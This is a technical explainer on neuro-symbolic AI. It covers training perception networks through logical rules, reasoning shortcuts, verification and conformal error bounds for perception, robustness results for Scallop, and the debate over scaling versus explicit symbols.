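Suppose the network gives the first image a 60% probability of being a 3 and 40% of being a 5, and gives the second 70% for a 2 and 30% for a 0. The pair 3 and 2 has a probability of 0.42, and the pair 5 and 0 has 0.12, so the probability that the digits add up to 5 is 0.54. Training adjusts the network to raise that probability. Moving one percentage point from "5" to "3" in the first image raises it by 0.4 points, and moving one from "0" to "2" in the second raises it by 0.2. Both changes move the network toward the correct digits, although the label gives only their sum.

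If the network had initially favoured 5 and 0, the same calculation would have pushed it further towards them. Other pairs have to correct that error, such as a similar 3 next to a clear 4 with the label "7".

The calculation has to be differentiable, so that a program can work out how much the result changes when each input changes slightly. Ordinary logic isn't differentiable, because a statement jumps from false to true with nothing in between. Van Krieken (2024), in *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems*, studies two ways around this. One is to calculate with probabilities, as above. The other is fuzzy logic, which gives each statement a degree of truth between 0 and 1 and replaces "and" with a formula such as the product or the minimum. The choice of formula affects what the network learns. With the minimum, only the least true statement affects the result, so training corrects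 only that one.

DeepProbLog, a logic programming language with neural networks built in, and Scallop, a later system, both train detectors through a symbolic program. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) explains how DeepProbLog keeps the sum over possible combinations manageable. Two digits have 100 combinations but ten have 10 billion, so DeepProbLog first compiles the rule into a more compact calculation that gives the same result. Other methods use the rule only as a penalty during training. They need less computation to run afterwards, but the trained network can break the rule, as could happen with the ontology that Strader and colleagues used for outdoor maps.

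### One label for a whole sequence

*NeSyA* (short for neurosymbolic automata; Manginas, Paliouras and De Raedt, 2024) extends this kind of training to temporal rules. Each training example is a sequence of images with a single label that shows only whether the sequence obeys the rule. In the paper's main example, the rule is that if the driver is tired or the road is blocked, the car must not be going fast in the next image.

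The automaton for this rule has three states. Suppose the network gives the first image probabilities of 0.8 for "tired", 0.3 for "blocked" and 0.6 for "fast", and gives the second 0.7, 0.9 and 0.3.

| State | After image 1 | After image 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule kept, any speed allowed next | 0.14 | 0.022 |
| Rule kept, must not go fast next | 0.86 | 0.720 |
| Rule broken | 0 | 0.258 |

The 0.14 is the probability that the driver is not tired and the road is not blocked (0.2 × 0.7). The sequence breaks the rule if the first image shows a tired driver or a blocked road (1 − 0.14 = 0.86) and the second shows a fast car (0.3). The probability that it breaks the rule is therefore 0.86 × 0.3 = 0.258, and the probability that it obeys the rule is 0.742.

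If the sequence is labelled as obeying the rule, training adjusts the network to raise that figure. Lowering the probability of "fast" in the second image by one point raises the figure by 0.86 points, so training corrects that probability most. The probabilities of "fast" in the first image and of "tired" and "blocked" in the second don't affect the figure, so the network learns nothing about them from the label. Each new image adds one multiplication by a small table of probabilities, so the computation grows in proportion to the length of the sequence.

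The first test used artificial images in which noisy emojis stood for up to six symbols. The network trained on 100 sequences that obeyed a rule and 100 that didn't. On sequences of 30 images, NeSyA's accuracy on three rules was 100%, 94% and 97%. An earlier system based on fuzzy logic scored 98%, 55% and 50%; guessing would score 50%. On the most complex rule, NeSyA took 0.08 seconds per training step, while DeepStochLog, a more general system, took about 30 seconds.

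These results don't show whether the detector would work on sequences longer than those it was trained on. Manginas and colleagues generated the test sequences in the same way as the training ones, and none had more than 30 images, or ten seconds of video at three frames per second. The automaton works at any length, but the detector's errors still accumulate over a long recording, as with the "always" queries described earlier. Each label also becomes less informative as sequences get longer. With three symbols, one yes-or-no label guides 90 judgements in a 30-image sequence and 32,400 in an hour of video.

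In the second test, the navigation task, an agent moves around a small grid. The episode ends when the agent hits an obstacle for the second time or opens a door after picking up a key. The baseline is a neural network with a memory that it updates at every step. The scores are F1 averaged over the two possible answers, "ends next" and "continues".

| Training examples | NeSyA | Neural baseline |
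|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

NeSyA was given the rule, while the baseline had to learn it from the examples. The rule therefore replaced a few dozen examples here. That is valuable if each example is a military drone flight, but much less so if the developers have a million clips.

### Right answers from the wrong symbols

A reasoning shortcut occurs when a system learns the wrong symbols but still reaches the right final answer. Marconato and colleagues illustrate it with a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The training labels are only "stop" or "go". If the network learns to report pedestrians as red lights and vice versa, it still gets every training answer right because the rule treats the two alike.

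The developers then add a rule for emergencies, in which the car may pass a red light if there are no pedestrians:

| In the street | Network reports | Ordinary rule | Emergency rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian only | Red light only | Stop (right) | Go (wrong) |
| Red light only | Pedestrian only | Stop (right) | Stop (wrong) |
| Both | Both | Stop (right) | Stop (right) |
| Neither | Neither | Go (right) | Go (right) |

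In the first row, the car drives at the pedestrian. The logic is correct and the network is as accurate as before, but "pedestrian" in the rule no longer refers to pedestrians. Even when the car acts correctly, its explanation is wrong, because it reports that it stopped for a red light.

Too few training examples can also cause shortcuts. Suppose there are only two training pairs, a 4 and a 5 with the label "9", and a 3 and a 2 with the label "5". A network that reads 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6 gets both sums right, but given a 4 and a 2, it answers 7 instead of 6. Adding a pair of 2s with the label "4", and a 4 and a 2 with the label "6", removes this shortcut because only the correct reading fits all four labels.

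But no amount of ordinary driving data would fix the swap between pedestrians and red lights, because both readings give the same answer in every possible street. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces such shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. They can also occur in arithmetic. If the label gives only the remainder when the sum of two digits from 0 to 3 is divided by 4, a network can shift every digit by two places (reading 0 as 2 and 3 as 1, for example) without changing any answer.

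The rule about tired drivers and blocked roads has the same symmetry. A network could swap "tired" and "blocked" and still classify every sequence correctly. The NeSyA test seems to measure accuracy on whole sequences, so a score of 100% doesn't show that the network learned what either symbol means.

*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes a cruder kind of shortcut, in which networks satisfy "if P then Q" by never reporting P. For example, a network trained on the rule "if a child is present, the car slows down" could satisfy it by never reporting a child. Similarly, van Krieken points out that a network can satisfy the rule that two handwritten digits add up to a third by reading all three as zero.

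### Remedies for shortcuts

The most direct remedy is to label some of the symbols. Even a few images labelled "pedestrian, no red light" provide evidence against the swap, but training through logic was supposed to avoid the work of labelling. Training on several tasks at once can also work. If the training data had included emergencies, the swap would have produced wrong answers, and training would have corrected it.

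*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) tests a way to reduce labelling by using prototypes, which are reference examples for each symbol. The network compares each new image with the prototypes, which keeps each symbol tied to something a person has identified. With very few labels, the method substantially improved the symbols that networks learned in two artificial tasks and on dashcam images.

Developers can also detect shortcuts, instead of preventing them, by training several networks on the same data and checking whether they disagree about the symbols. If half of them output "pedestrian" and the other half "red light", the training data probably didn't determine which is which. In the August 2026 version of their overview, Marconato and colleagues still call it an open problem to find an effective remedy that doesn't require much labelling.

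### Prompting a large model instead

Developers may no longer need to train the detector. Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models* for prompting a foundation model, a large network trained on general data, to identify the symbols, and then passing these to an ordinary program. They compared this approach with Scallop and a similar training method on five tasks. They prompted models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which are now far less capable than the best models.

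| Dataset | Task | Lead of training over prompting (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum5 | Add five handwritten digits | +11 |
| HWF5 | Evaluate a handwritten formula | +25 |
| Leaf | Name a plant from a photograph of its leaf | +31 |
| CLEVR | Answer a question about a picture of simple shapes | −15 |
| CLUTRR | Work out a family relationship from a text | −39 |

Training did better on three of the five, so these results alone don't support replacing it. Stein and colleagues base their case on three "pitfalls" of training.

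Training a specialised detector brings diminishing returns, a problem called the compute pitfall. Larger foundation models came closer to the performance of the trained systems, and they outperformed Scallop on CLEVR and CLUTRR. Newer models have probably narrowed the gap further, but only a new test could show by how much.

The data pitfall is overfitting to one dataset. When the researchers added slight noise to the images, training lost 21 points on the handwritten formulas and prompting lost 6. On the leaves, the losses were 11 and 6. If these figures are for the same systems as the table, training would still be ahead on both of these tasks, but it fell behind on Sum5. This is brittleness in the strict sense, since people can easily read the noisy digits.

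The evidence from individual images is weaker. Scallop correctly read an ambiguous digit as a 2, while Gemini read it as a 1. The researchers suggest that Scallop had memorised the image, but it may instead have learned how people in that collection write a 2.

The program pitfall is similar to the reasoning shortcut, but it also includes cases in which a faulty program gives the right answer only if the network outputs false symbols. In a CLEVR example, Scallop's network labeled a large blue sphere as small, but its answer was still right because the question didn't depend on the sphere. The prompted model labeled the sphere correctly but got the size of a cube wrong, and because the question did depend on the cube, its answer was wrong.

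To measure how common this is, the researchers took the questions that Scallop answered correctly and prompting didn't. Scallop had the correct symbols in only 14% of these cases on CLEVR, 16% on Leaf and none on CLUTRR. These figures cover only questions that the prompted model got wrong, so they don't give the error rate over all questions. On Leaf, the "correct" symbols are also uncertain. Most human raters disagreed with Scallop about the edge and shape of the leaves, but they often disagreed with each other too, and on texture their agreement was barely above chance.

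Scallop's 31-point lead on Leaf may still be useful. Its network seems to have learned to use features of the photographs that identify the species, and to output whichever symbols make the program return the right name. That is enough for a user who wants only the name, but a botanist who reads "finely serrated edge" in the explanation may be misled.

Stein and colleagues acknowledge that there are still good reasons to train a model. Foundation models may contain little knowledge of a specialised field such as radar imagery. A drone may not have the computing power to run a large model, but it could run a small trained detector. Developers can also fine-tune a foundation model by training it further on their own data, which the researchers expect to work better than prompting in many cases. Fine-tuning needs far less data than training from scratch, though it can bring back some of the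 same pitfalls.

Logic can still help without this training. In the same paper, Gemini with a program answered complex CLEVR and CLUTRR questions more accurately than Gemini reasoning in words, and its accuracy fell less as the questions became more complex.

### Rewarding a model for finding the evidence

Logic can also help train a foundation model to search. *Incentivizing Vision Language Models to Search for Long Video Question Answering* presents VSeek, a system that starts with Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking, a small VLM. The VLM writes a search phrase, receives up to 16 frames from matching clips, and then either searches again or answers. During training, it attempts each question several times and learns to favour the attempts that receive a higher reward.

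To calculate the reward, a language model turns the question and its correct answer into a temporal-logic formula. In one example, the question is what topping a woman adds after she pours hot water and spoons yogurt into a bowl. The propositions are "woman", "pours water", "spoons yogurt" and "adds strawberry". The reward is 0.7 for a correct answer plus 0.3 times the share of propositions that appear in the retrieved clips. A correct answer with three of the four propositions earns 0.925, and a wrong answer with the same clips earns 0.225. This gives the VLM some credit for a good search even when it answers wrongly.

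The formula is in effect a checklist that ignores the order of events, including the "after" in the question, because the VLM may reasonably search for a later event first. The same network, ViCLIP, finds the clips and judges their content, so a search can earn credit for a clip that ViCLIP has misread.

The table gives accuracy on a single attempt. The two versions without search received 64 evenly spaced frames, while VSeek used about 32.

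| Benchmark | Base VLM (%) | Instruct version (%) | VSeek, answer reward only (%) | VSeek, with logic reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongVideoBench | 51.7 | 54.4 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| Video-MME | 58.1 | 63.7 | 59.3 | 61.4 |
| MLVU | 58.0 | 61.9 | 66.7 | 67.9 |
| LVBench | 35.6 | 38.7 | 40.0 | 38.8 |
| CG-Bench-mini | 31.6 | 34.7 | 33.2 | 32.3 |

VSeek scored up to 9.9 points higher than its base VLM, but most of the larger gains came from learning to search, which required only the answer reward. The logic reward raised scores by 0.4 to 2.1 points on the first three benchmarks and lowered them by about 1 point on the last two, which the researchers had kept out of training. They attribute the drop to search phrases that had become too specialised to the training videos.

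The Instruct version is a sister model of the same size that answers without first writing out its reasoning. It had none of this training, yet it beat VSeek on Video-MME and CG-Bench-mini. (The paper gives a larger Instruct model identical scores on four of the five benchmarks, so one of the two rows may be a copying error.)

The benefit of the logic reward doesn't grow consistently with video length. On Video-MME, the reward added 3.9 points for videos of 10 to 60 minutes and less than 2 for shorter ones. On MLVU, it added 1.8 points for videos under 10 minutes, 0.9 for those of 10 to 60 minutes, and nothing for those over an hour. The effect also depends on the algorithm used to train the VLM, since the reward improved results with two algorithms and made them worse with a third.

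## What does a logical guarantee cover when perception can be wrong?

A logical guarantee covers the step from the detections to the answer. If a model checker calculates a probability of 0.73 for "car until pedestrian", that figure is exact for the automaton the system built. The figure can still be wrong about the road if the detector made errors, or fail to answer the user's question if the formula doesn't express it correctly. Statistical methods can put a bound on the detector's likely error, but only in conditions similar to those where its errors were measured.

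### How a verified answer can be false

With a correct model checker, an answer can still be false for several reasons:

- The detector misses something or invents it. If a parked van hides most of a child, the automaton may contain no child, and the model checker works from that.
- The confidence scores are poorly calibrated. If a detector gives 0.9 to cars but is right only 70% of the time, the calculated probability that a car is present in three independent frames is 0.73, while the true one is 0.34.
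- Neighbouring frames share an error, such as a poster mistaken for a pedestrian, but the calculation treats each frame as independent.
- The formula doesn't match the question, like the granola formula that required two successive actions to happen at once.
- The formula omits something that matters. A car can obey a rule about pedestrians and red lights while it drives at a cyclist.

Better detection helps only with the first three. For the last two, a person has to test the formula on short sequences with known answers and think about what it leaves out.

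Even modest errors in the scores can change the result. If each of the six probabilities in the three-frame example of "car until pedestrian" could be wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction, the clip's probability could be anywhere from 0.48 to 0.94. The system could no longer guarantee that this probability exceeds the threshold of 0.5.

CPS-VO's *Neuro-Symbolic Bridge*, a description of a research project that runs until 2027, describes a fundamental mismatch between symbolic components and neural networks. Symbolic components typically assume that their inputs have known probabilities or bounded errors. Neural networks often violate those assumptions when conditions change, and the guarantee then no longer applies.

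### Verifying the network and the logic together

Researchers can extend the proof to include the network. Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, calculate how far the final probability can move if every pixel of an image changes by up to a small fixed amount. In their example, one network looks for a red light and a car in front, and another chooses whether to brake or accelerate. The rule is that the car must brake if either is present. The probability that it obeys is:

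P(brake) + P(accelerate) × P(no red light) × P(no car in front)

If the probability of braking is 70%, of a red light 60% and of a car in front 80%, this comes to 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.724. If small changes to the pixels could move each probability by up to 0.1, the lowest possible result would be 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.612. This is above 0.5, so the system passes the check for this image.

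An exact calculation becomes impractical as the number of detections grows. In the worst case, a program has to try every combination of the lowest and highest value of each detection, and 40 detections have about a trillion combinations. The team instead sends a range of values through each step of the network and the logic, which is much faster. A system that passes this check is robust to those pixel changes, but one that fails may still be robust, because the method can overestimate how far the result might move.

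The team applied this method to real driving images and two six-layer networks, which are tiny compared with a VLM. *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* (2026) describes the same difficulty across the field, where guarantees for neural networks often depend on simplified assumptions or large amounts of computation.

The proof also doesn't show that the detections are correct. Suppose the network misses a real red light on an empty road, giving the red light a probability of 0.05, a car in front 0.05 and acceleration 0.95. The calculated probability that the car obeys the rule is then 0.91, even though it is about to run the light. If small pixel changes can't lower that figure below 0.5, the system passes the check. The proof doesn't cover snow on a traffic light either, because snow changes the pixels by far more than the check allows for.

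### Putting a bound on perception error

Conformal prediction uses a detector's past errors to set a bound on its next one. Suppose that a network estimates a car's position, and engineers have recorded 99 drives with accurate positions for comparison. They note the largest error in each drive and sort these 99 errors from smallest to largest. For a failure rate α, they take the error at this rank, where N is the number of drives and any fraction rounds up:

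rank = (N + 1) × (1 − α)

For 99 drives and α = 5%, that is the 95th error in the list. If it is 1.8 metres, there is at least a 95% chance that the error stays within 1.8 metres throughout the next drive, because that drive's largest error is equally likely to have any rank among the largest errors of all 100 drives.

The method doesn't depend on how the network works or what pattern its errors follow, but it assumes exchangeability, meaning that, statistically, the new drive could have been any of the 100. Drives from the same roads and season may meet this assumption, but frames within one drive do not, because an error in one frame makes an error in the next more likely.

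Engineers can cover a long recording by setting a separate bound for each frame and dividing the 5% failure rate among the frames. An hour at three frames per second has 10,800 frames, so each frame's bound can fail only about 0.0005% of the time. Setting a finite bound at that level takes about 216,000 calibration recordings. Engineers need only 19 if they set a single bound from the largest error in each recording, but those recordings must be as long as the ones the bound will cover. If each hour has a 95% chance of staying within the bound, and hours are independent, ten hours have only a 60% chance of all staying within it.

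A single error bound is also larger than necessary at most moments, because it has to cover the hardest one. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) sets different bounds for different regions of a car's position. It divides the permitted 5% failure rate among the regions, then uses the car's known physics to calculate everywhere the car could go if the errors stayed within the bounds.

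They tested this on Mountain Car, a simulation in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. A network estimated the car's position from pictures, and each run lasted 90 steps. The perception errors stayed within the bounds in 94.7% to 96.1% of 2,000 test runs, close to the 95% target. With seven regions, the ranges of possible positions were 21% narrower in total than with the best method that sets bounds by time. However, reported verification time rose from 48 hours to 256 hours, for a simulation with one moving object and known physics.

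A proposition such as "a child is present" needs a different kind of bound, since it is either true or false. Conformal prediction can give a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. In an unclear frame the set contains both "yes" and "no", so the system has to evaluate the logical rule for both. If a recording has many unclear frames, the only safe answer may be that the system can't tell.

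### Why a new region or year can break the bound

In their simulation, Geng and colleagues gave blurred pictures to a network trained on clear ones, which they describe as a test under distribution shift. They also used blurred runs to calculate the bounds, so the test shows that the method can give a valid bound for a network in unfamiliar conditions if engineers have calibration data from those conditions. It doesn't show that a bound calculated on clear pictures would hold for blurred ones.

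Suppose engineers calibrate a detector on drives in Texas and use it in Norway. The bound still holds for 95% of drives on clear roads, but 30% of the Norwegian drives have snow, and half of those exceed the bound. It therefore holds for only 81.5% of Norwegian drives overall, although the software still reports 95%. The same can happen over time if the signs change or the camera lens gets scratched. Changing the car's software can also invalidate the bound, because the car may then drive in places or at speeds that the calibration drives didn't include. For this reason, Geng and colleagues collected every run with the same controller.

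Recalibrating on drives from the new place restores the guarantee, but it requires measuring the true answers there. The restored guarantee still applies only to the average over drives. If 5% of drives happen at night, the bound could fail on all of them and a 95% guarantee would still hold, as long as the bound never failed by day.

### How Scallop systems cope with noise and attacks

Whether adding logic makes a system more robust is a separate question from whether engineers can prove anything about it. Richards, Yaros and colleagues (2025) tested robustness in *On the Promise for Assurance of Differentiable Neurosymbolic Reasoning Paradigms*. They compared Scallop, the system described earlier that trains a network through a logical program, with purely neural models that used the same type of network for perception.

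The tasks included adding handwritten digits, counting how many digits were 3s or 4s, and identifying photographed objects, leaves and spoken words. In another task, Pathfinder, the models judged whether a line connected two dots. For every image task except Pathfinder, the researchers tested the models on images with distortions such as blur and fog. They also simulated an attacker who had full access to each model, including its logic, and made tiny changes to the input to cause errors.

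In the table, "lost" means the drop in accuracy as a percentage of the model's original accuracy. All the Scallop results are for models trained with the three most likely explanations for each answer (k = 3). Attack strength varied between tasks, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Accuracy: neural | Accuracy: Scallop | Lost to attack: neural | Lost to attack: Scallop | Lost to distortion: neural | Lost to distortion: Scallop |
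|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 3 digits | 97.5 | 97.8 | 18.1 | 6.6 | 48.3 | 35.3 |
| Add 5 digits | 28.3 | 96.3 | 99.1 | 10.4 | 58.4 | 47.9 |
| Count 3s and 4s among 5 digits | 97.5 | 98.1 | 31.4 | 9.0 | 27.8 | 14.5 |
| Name an object (CIFAR-10) | 77.2 | 71.3 | 97.2 | 94.3 | 19.6 | 18.7 |
| Name a leaf | 86.3 | 81.8 | 60.0 | 70.5 | 30.2 | 29.7 |
| Pathfinder | 72.6 | 73.4 | 71.3 | 99.0 | – | – |
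| Name a spoken word | 86.2 | 84.8 | 66.4 | 86.9 | – | – |

Scallop was clearly more robust than the neural model at arithmetic and counting. The counting result is the better evidence, because both models were about equally accurate before the attacks. Afterwards, the neural model was right about 67% of the time and Scallop 89%. The researchers attribute this to the neural model having to learn to count from examples, and what it learns is easier to disrupt than an exact program.

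The counting task also tests, on a small scale, how input size affects accuracy under attack. As the number of images rose from two to five, the share of accuracy lost to attacks rose from 5.4% to 31.4% for the neural model and from 3.2% to 9.0% for Scallop. Logic slowed the decline but didn't stop it, because each extra image is another that the network can misread. The largest input was five small images, which is far less than an hour of video.

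Distorting photographs of objects reduced Scallop's accuracy by a slightly smaller proportion than the neural model's, but Scallop started lower and remained less accurate, at about 58% against 62%. The knowledge in this task consisted of facts such as "has wheels" and "is a mammal", which the network had to infer from the pictures. With 5% of the training data, Scallop scored 30% on this task and the neural model scored 41%. On adding three digits, also with 5% of the data, Scallop scored 92% and the neural model 18%. Logic can therefore make up for missing data when it supplies an operation that is hard to learn, but not in general.

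Scallop did not reliably improve calibration either. The researchers grouped predictions by confidence and measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy. For sums of five digits, the gap was 35 percentage points for the neural model and 3 for Scallop. For objects, it was 13 for the neural model and 16 for Scallop, so a system with a correct program can still produce misleading probabilities.

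On Pathfinder, the Scallop models learned a reasoning shortcut. They signaled the answer by switching one dot on or off in the same place in every image, instead of tracing lines. They were about as accurate as the neural model, but attacks removed 97% to 99% of their accuracy, compared with 71% of the neural model's. Richards and colleagues plausibly link the vulnerability to the shortcut, but Scallop was also more vulnerable than the neural model on leaves and spoken words, where they don't report a shortcut. Training a Pathfinder model without the shortcut and repeating the attack would show how much of the difference the shortcut caused.

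Reducing the number of explanations to one at test time made almost no difference. For sums of three digits, accuracy fell from 97.8% to 97.7%, and the loss under attack fell from 6.6% to 6.2%. The paper calls this number reasoning depth, but it counts alternative explanations rather than successive steps, so the result is weak evidence about long chains of reasoning. The number used in training may matter more. For spoken words, raising it from 3 to 20 narrowed the accuracy gap between well-represented and under-represented groups of speakers from 11.2 points to 2.6. The neural model's gap was 6.5 points.

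### What the ANSR teams have shown

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory paid for the Scallop study from its own research budget, so it wasn't a test of ANSR's systems. In 2023, DARPA named the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory as the programme's evaluator. Under the DARPA call, the evaluator should act as a red team, attacking the systems to test the developers' claims. The programme's teams should also identify the situations in which they can't give assurance, and estimate the risk there.

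Two of the three experiments planned for the first phase, on safe manoeuvres and on building a shared picture of the area, were easier than the real task because they assumed perfect perception. A system could pass them without showing that its logic tolerates missed or false detections. The second phase was supposed to join perception and decisions, and the third to test a complete surveillance mission in live exercises.

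DARPA planned 48 months of work from a nominal start in January 2023, which would put the final exercises around the beginning of 2027. Forecast International's *Intelligent Partnership in War* gives the programme's budget as $19 million in fiscal year 2025 and $4 million in 2026. It attributes the drop to an accounting change and probably to the programme's approaching end.

Neither DARPA nor Johns Hopkins appears to have published the red team's results. Each team must report to DARPA after every phase, so unpublished results may exist. Most of the published evidence, including the length test by Choi and colleagues and the figures in Jha's talk on partly blocked views, comes from the developers. Khare and colleagues' test of NSVS-TL on short clips is a useful outside check on one method, but it didn't include attacks or a full mission.

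Vanderbilt University's *Assured Neuro Symbolic Components and Systems (ANSCS)*, the project page of one of the ANSR teams, states that neuro-symbolic systems should be easier to verify and perform better, but acknowledges that these claims "have not been substantiated in convincing, scaled examples". The page is undated, but its contract number suggests an award in 2023. It also describes outcomes the team hopes for, so the remark probably reflects what was known when the project began, not what the programme has achieved. Without published results from the red team, there is no public evidence that ANSR has since produced such examples.

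### Tracing a mistake to a detection or a rule

Even without a guarantee, a system with explicit symbols makes errors easier to trace. If it misses a school-zone scene that an engineer knows is in the recording, the engineer can tell from the scores for those frames whether the detector failed to detect the children or the formula didn't allow for a hidden sign.

The Pathfinder models show how useful this can be. Their accuracy did not reveal the shortcut, but Richards and colleagues found it when they plotted the dots and lines that the network reported. *Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2025) proposes using a scene graph to check a detector's output against the surrounding scene automatically. Such a check can catch a mistake only if the mistake breaks an expected relation, so it might miss a detector reporting a child on a pavement where there is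 none.

Making errors traceable can reduce accuracy. Ly, Richards and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroSymbolic Approaches as a Vector for Assured Artificial Intelligence*, compared neuro-symbolic and ordinary networks at identifying aircraft in two sets of images. The neuro-symbolic models scored 89.7% and 91.1%, against 92.1% and 92.5% for the ordinary ones, but their mistakes could be traced to specific attributes the network had misidentified. On the first set, the neuro-symbolic model made about 24 more errors per thousand images. The trace makes up for this only if it helps people correct at least that many more errors than they would without it, and more if it also leads them to reject some right answers.

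Neither comparison measures whether traces, the records of how a system reached its answers, help people judge those answers. Richards and colleagues count a system as more interpretable if it produces intermediate symbols and a trace, whether or not anyone can use them. A direct test would give analysts the same predictions with and without traces, then count the errors they catch and the correct answers they reject. It should include reasoning shortcuts, because a trace with the wrong symbols could make people trust a wrong answer more.

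Traces are also less helpful when a system misses a scene and nobody knows it. A person can check a false match by opening the frames and looking at the detections. But if the system misses a scene in an hour of video, the trace is a list of low scores for thousands of frames, with no indication of which one is wrong.

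## Could larger neural models solve the problem without explicit symbols?

Larger neural models might solve the problem without explicit symbols, but the evidence so far comes from short videos and games, not long recordings. In 2020, a neural model outperformed systems with handwritten rules on a well-known test of reasoning about video. In 2026, a general-purpose model called GPT-6 Astra learned to play unfamiliar games without instructions. It also wrote down the rules of those games in its own symbolic shorthand, so both sides of the dispute can cite the result as evidence.

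### The case for more computation

The best-known argument for relying on larger models comes from *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). Sutton argues that AI researchers have repeatedly built their own knowledge of a problem into programs. This helps at first, but progress then levels off, and a general method that uses far more computation overtakes it. In chess, for example, a program based on massive search beat the world champion in 1997. In a speech recognition competition that DARPA sponsored in the 1970s, programs that used knowledge of words and the human vocal tract lost to statistical methods.

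The argument assumes that computation will keep getting cheaper and that the world is too complex for people to write down. Sutton names space and objects among the things researchers should stop building in. If he is right, the eight relations between regions and the rule that buildings don't touch water will eventually limit a system that uses them.

But Sutton's argument counts against some symbolic components more than others. He recommends two general methods, learning and search, and a chess program searches through explicit board positions using the exact rules of the game. Model checking is also a general method, and its operator "until" contains no knowledge about roads or children. The rule about buildings and water, however, is the kind of human knowledge he warns against.

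Sutton's claim is hard to refute because "the long run" has no end date, so his supporters can dismiss any advantage of built-in knowledge as temporary. A fairer test would compare systems with and without the same rules at several sizes. If he is right, the advantage from the rules should shrink and then reverse as the systems grow. An advantage that stayed the same through a thousandfold increase in computation would be strong evidence against him.

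### The case for symbols

Scaling laws describe how models improve as their parameters, training data and computation grow. *Neurosymbolic AI as an antithesis to scaling laws* (Velasquez, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) accepts that scaling has improved models but argues that it has become too expensive. The paper cites an estimate of $191 million for training Google's Gemini Ultra. It also calculates that a human brain uses about 3.15 megawatt-hours in its first 18 years, while training GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because every brain has to learn separately while one trained model can serve millions of people. Divided among more than about 400 users, GPT-3's training took less energy per person than a brain uses in those 18 years, though running the model also takes energy.

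Velasquez and colleagues' second premise is that symbols can replace some of the data and parameters. Networks learn easily where small changes in the input have small effects on the right answer, but need many more examples where the answer changes abruptly. At those points, they propose translating the network's representation into symbols, reasoning with the symbols, and translating the result back. They offer this as a vision for future systems and don't test it.

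Their best evidence is a system that predicts how an off-road vehicle will move. It has the laws of physics built in, and it matched the best existing system while using 1% of the training data and 96.9% fewer parameters. Exact knowledge can greatly reduce the data and parameters a model needs, but nobody has an equally exact law for what a child looks like or where people will cross a road.

Velasquez and colleagues also offer a counterexample to Sutton's argument. AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, first learned from 987,000 recorded games between people. A version trained without those games did worse than amateur players, though Velasquez and colleagues concede that longer training might have closed the gap. A bigger problem is that recorded games are data, not rules, so the example shows the value of learning from people but provides little evidence about explicit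 symbols.

Velasquez and his co-authors conclude that symbols and scaling are complementary, despite the word "antithesis" in their title. Their claim about efficiency would fail if neural models without built-in rules generally reached the same accuracy with as little data and computation. The claim is most likely to hold where data are scarce. Deng and Li (2025), in *How large language models need symbolism*, argue that scaling laws work only when data are abundant. Data on unusual accidents are scarce, since a camera may record for years before it captures one. Velasquez and some of his co-authors also have close ties to DARPA's ANSR programme. He and Neema wrote the ANSR document that their paper cites, and another co-author works at the laboratory that DARPA chose to evaluate the programme.

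In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) base their case more on reliability than on cost, arguing that purely neural models have limitations that may be impossible to fix. For example, a network can give some probability to outputs that break a rule, so it isn't guaranteed to obey the rule. Networks also struggle when conditions differ from those in training. Belle and Marcus cite 2025 studies from Apple and Salesforce in which language models had trouble carrying out procedures exactly, and conclude that a separate logical solver seems unavoidable.

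Proponents of neuro-symbolic systems are right that a checker outside the network can block an output that breaks a rule, if the checker receives correct facts. Their argument about changed conditions is weaker, because snow can cause errors in a neuro-symbolic system's detector too. The 2025 studies also can't establish the limits of later models. Their claim about reasoning would be refuted by a neural model that, without a solver or an interpreter, reliably carried out procedures on problems much larger than any in its training. Proponents don't claim that symbols are enough, and they acknowledge that networks trained with rules may still break those rules or learn the wrong symbols.

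### Colliding objects

CLEVRER is a useful historical case. It consists of short computer-generated videos of simple objects that move and collide, along with questions about them. Descriptive questions cover what happened, while the others cover why something happened, what will happen next, or what would have happened if, for example, one object had been absent.

Early neural networks could describe the videos but did badly on most other questions. NS-DR, a neuro-symbolic system, did much better. Its networks detected the objects, predicted their motion and translated each question into a small program, which a handwritten logic engine then ran. A later system, DCL, improved on NS-DR with a similar design. *Attention over learned object embeddings enables complex visual reasoning* (Ding, Hill and colleagues, 2020) then introduced Aloe, a neural model without a logic engine.

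| Model (% correct) | Descriptive | Explanatory | Predictive | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAC (V+), neural | 86.4 | 22.3 | 42.9 | 25.1 |
| NS-DR, neuro-symbolic | 88.1 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 42.2 |
| DCL, neuro-symbolic | 90.7 | 82.8 | 82.0 | 46.5 |
| Aloe, neural | 94.0 | 96.0 | 87.5 | 75.6 |
| Aloe without objects | 74.9 | 66.1 | 58.3 | 32.4 |

Aloe led on every type of question, and its largest lead over DCL was 29 points, on counterfactual questions. Such questions therefore don't require explicit rules, although someone could have concluded from NS-DR's results that they do.

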